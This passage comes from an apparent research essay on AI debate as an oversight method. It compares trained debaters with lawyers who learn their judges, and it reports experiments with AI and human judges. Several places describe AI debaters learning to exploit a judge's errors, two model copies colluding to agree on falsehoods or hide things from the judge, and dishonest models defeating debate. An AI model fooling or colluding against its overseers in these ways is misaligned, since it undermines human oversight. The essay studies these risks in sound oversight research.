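The judge's ability matters less here because the two systems settle many disagreements themselves. In an invented example, they start 100 exchanges with one of them right. They agree on the right answer in 50, agree on the wrong one in 20, and leave 30 unresolved. A judge who accepts every agreement and picks correctly in 55% of the unresolved cases is right about 67 times, compared with 55 if the same judge decided all 100 as debates at the same success rate. A judge who picks correctly 75% of the time would be right about 73 times with the new procedure and 75 times with debates. The procedure helps the weaker judge a lot, but accepting the 20 wrong agreements leaves the better judge slightly worse off.

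Thibaut and Walker would probably have approved of this procedure, since they thought adversarial procedure unsuitable for questions of fact. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the systems broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a fundamentally dishonest model could defeat both their procedure and debate. Cooperation also removes a safeguard, because two copies that share a false belief or a reason to hide something can agree and leave the judge with no objection to consider. If a developer used the judge's approval as a training signal, the copies might learn to agree on whatever the judge accepts. The procedure looks more useful for getting advice from models that a developer already has reason to trust.

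### Lawyers who know their judge

One could object that trained debaters are less new than they seem, because experienced court judges have spent years facing advocates who adapt. Lawyers study the judges they appear before. Large companies and prosecutors' offices go to court repeatedly, keep records of what worked and drop arguments that failed.

This point has some merit, particularly for lawyers as a profession. They have had centuries to learn what sways adjudicators in general, and an advocate inherits much of that knowledge.

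But a single lawyer learns very slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in win rate between two styles of opening statement, a lawyer would need about 3,100 verdicts. At 20 verdicts a year, that would take more than 150 years, while an AI debater can collect that many early in training.

The debater also gets more precise feedback. In Kenton and colleagues' method, the computer runs a debate up to a chosen turn, writes several versions of that turn, and has the judge score each one. To get similar feedback in court, a lawyer would have to give several closing speeches to the same jury after the same evidence, with the jurors forgetting each speech before hearing the next. Because the reward depends on eight votes, the debater can also learn from an argument that won one more vote but still lost.

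Court judges can learn too. They may recognize a tactic from last month, hear an opponent complain about it, or see a higher court reverse them for accepting it. Kenton and colleagues' judge had no memory of earlier debates. A developer can update the judge between rounds of training, but has to find out what fooled it, which is difficult without ground truth. Experience with repeat players may prepare a court judge for tactics that lawyers have discovered, but it is weak evidence that a judge could resist tactics found by a search on this scale.

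### From AI judges to people

This evidence would be more useful if people judged debates as AI models do. Debates about little-known technologies had made people more accurate, but when Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, the results were mixed. Some of the AI judges relied on their own knowledge. The researchers told half of the others to hold a true general belief about the topic and half to hold a false one, so that they started near 50%, as people did.

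| AI judge | Right before and after debate, own knowledge | Right before and after debate, instructed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85%, 90% | 52%, 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93%, 96% | 53%, 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92%, 91% | 50%, 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86%, 85% | 54%, 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85%, 79% | 52%, 51% |

Smaller models did worse. Gemma-3-4B, for example, fell from 72% to 48% when it relied on its own knowledge.

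The larger models mostly knew the answers already, so debate could add little and might confuse them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o started near 50%, they improved by 10 and 7 points, not far from the 11 points that people gained across three experiments. The results therefore don't show a simple difference between people and AI. But a belief that a model is told to hold is a poor imitation of a person's own. When GPT-5.2 was told to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 17% to 6% after the debate, perhaps because it was obeying the instructions, whereas nobody had told the people to keep their beliefs.

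The AI judges also differed a lot from each other. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at 85%, and debate moved them in opposite directions. A result from one AI judge may therefore not apply to another, let alone to a person. Majority voting clearly helped people but brought no significant gain for AI judges, even in groups of seven.

Human and AI judges seem to share some weaknesses, since the rhetoric that Liu and colleagues selected for its effect on AI judges also swayed people. Other weaknesses may be specific to humans or to AI. Kenton and colleagues used a judge and debaters from the same family of models, so the judge may have understood the debaters' mistakes better than a person would. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI systems are likely to make errors unlike human ones, which human reviewers may struggle to notice. People might also resist some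 tricks that work on a model, and would probably become suspicious after seeing the same trick many times.

The broad pattern in Kenton and colleagues' results seems more likely than the exact numbers to apply to human judges. A debater can exploit any judge's consistent errors, and an opponent can expose some of these attempts. How quickly hacking starts and whether 150 words is the right limit probably depend on the judge.

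In practice, debaters may rarely train with people as judges. If a developer instead trains a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, that model can make its own errors as well as those it learned from people. Kenton and colleagues expect each generation of AI to judge the training of the next, while people write the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure. An auditor needs to notice when a judge has started to reward the wrong thing, which is a different skill from deciding one debate well.

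Researchers could test people on trained debaters without training anything new. They could save debates from several stages of training against an AI judge and show them to laypeople, mathematicians and court judges. If people became less accurate on the later debates, the tricks learned on the AI judge would also work on people. If one group stayed more accurate than the others, a developer would have some reason to recruit judges from it. But that group would have faced only tricks selected to fool an AI judge.
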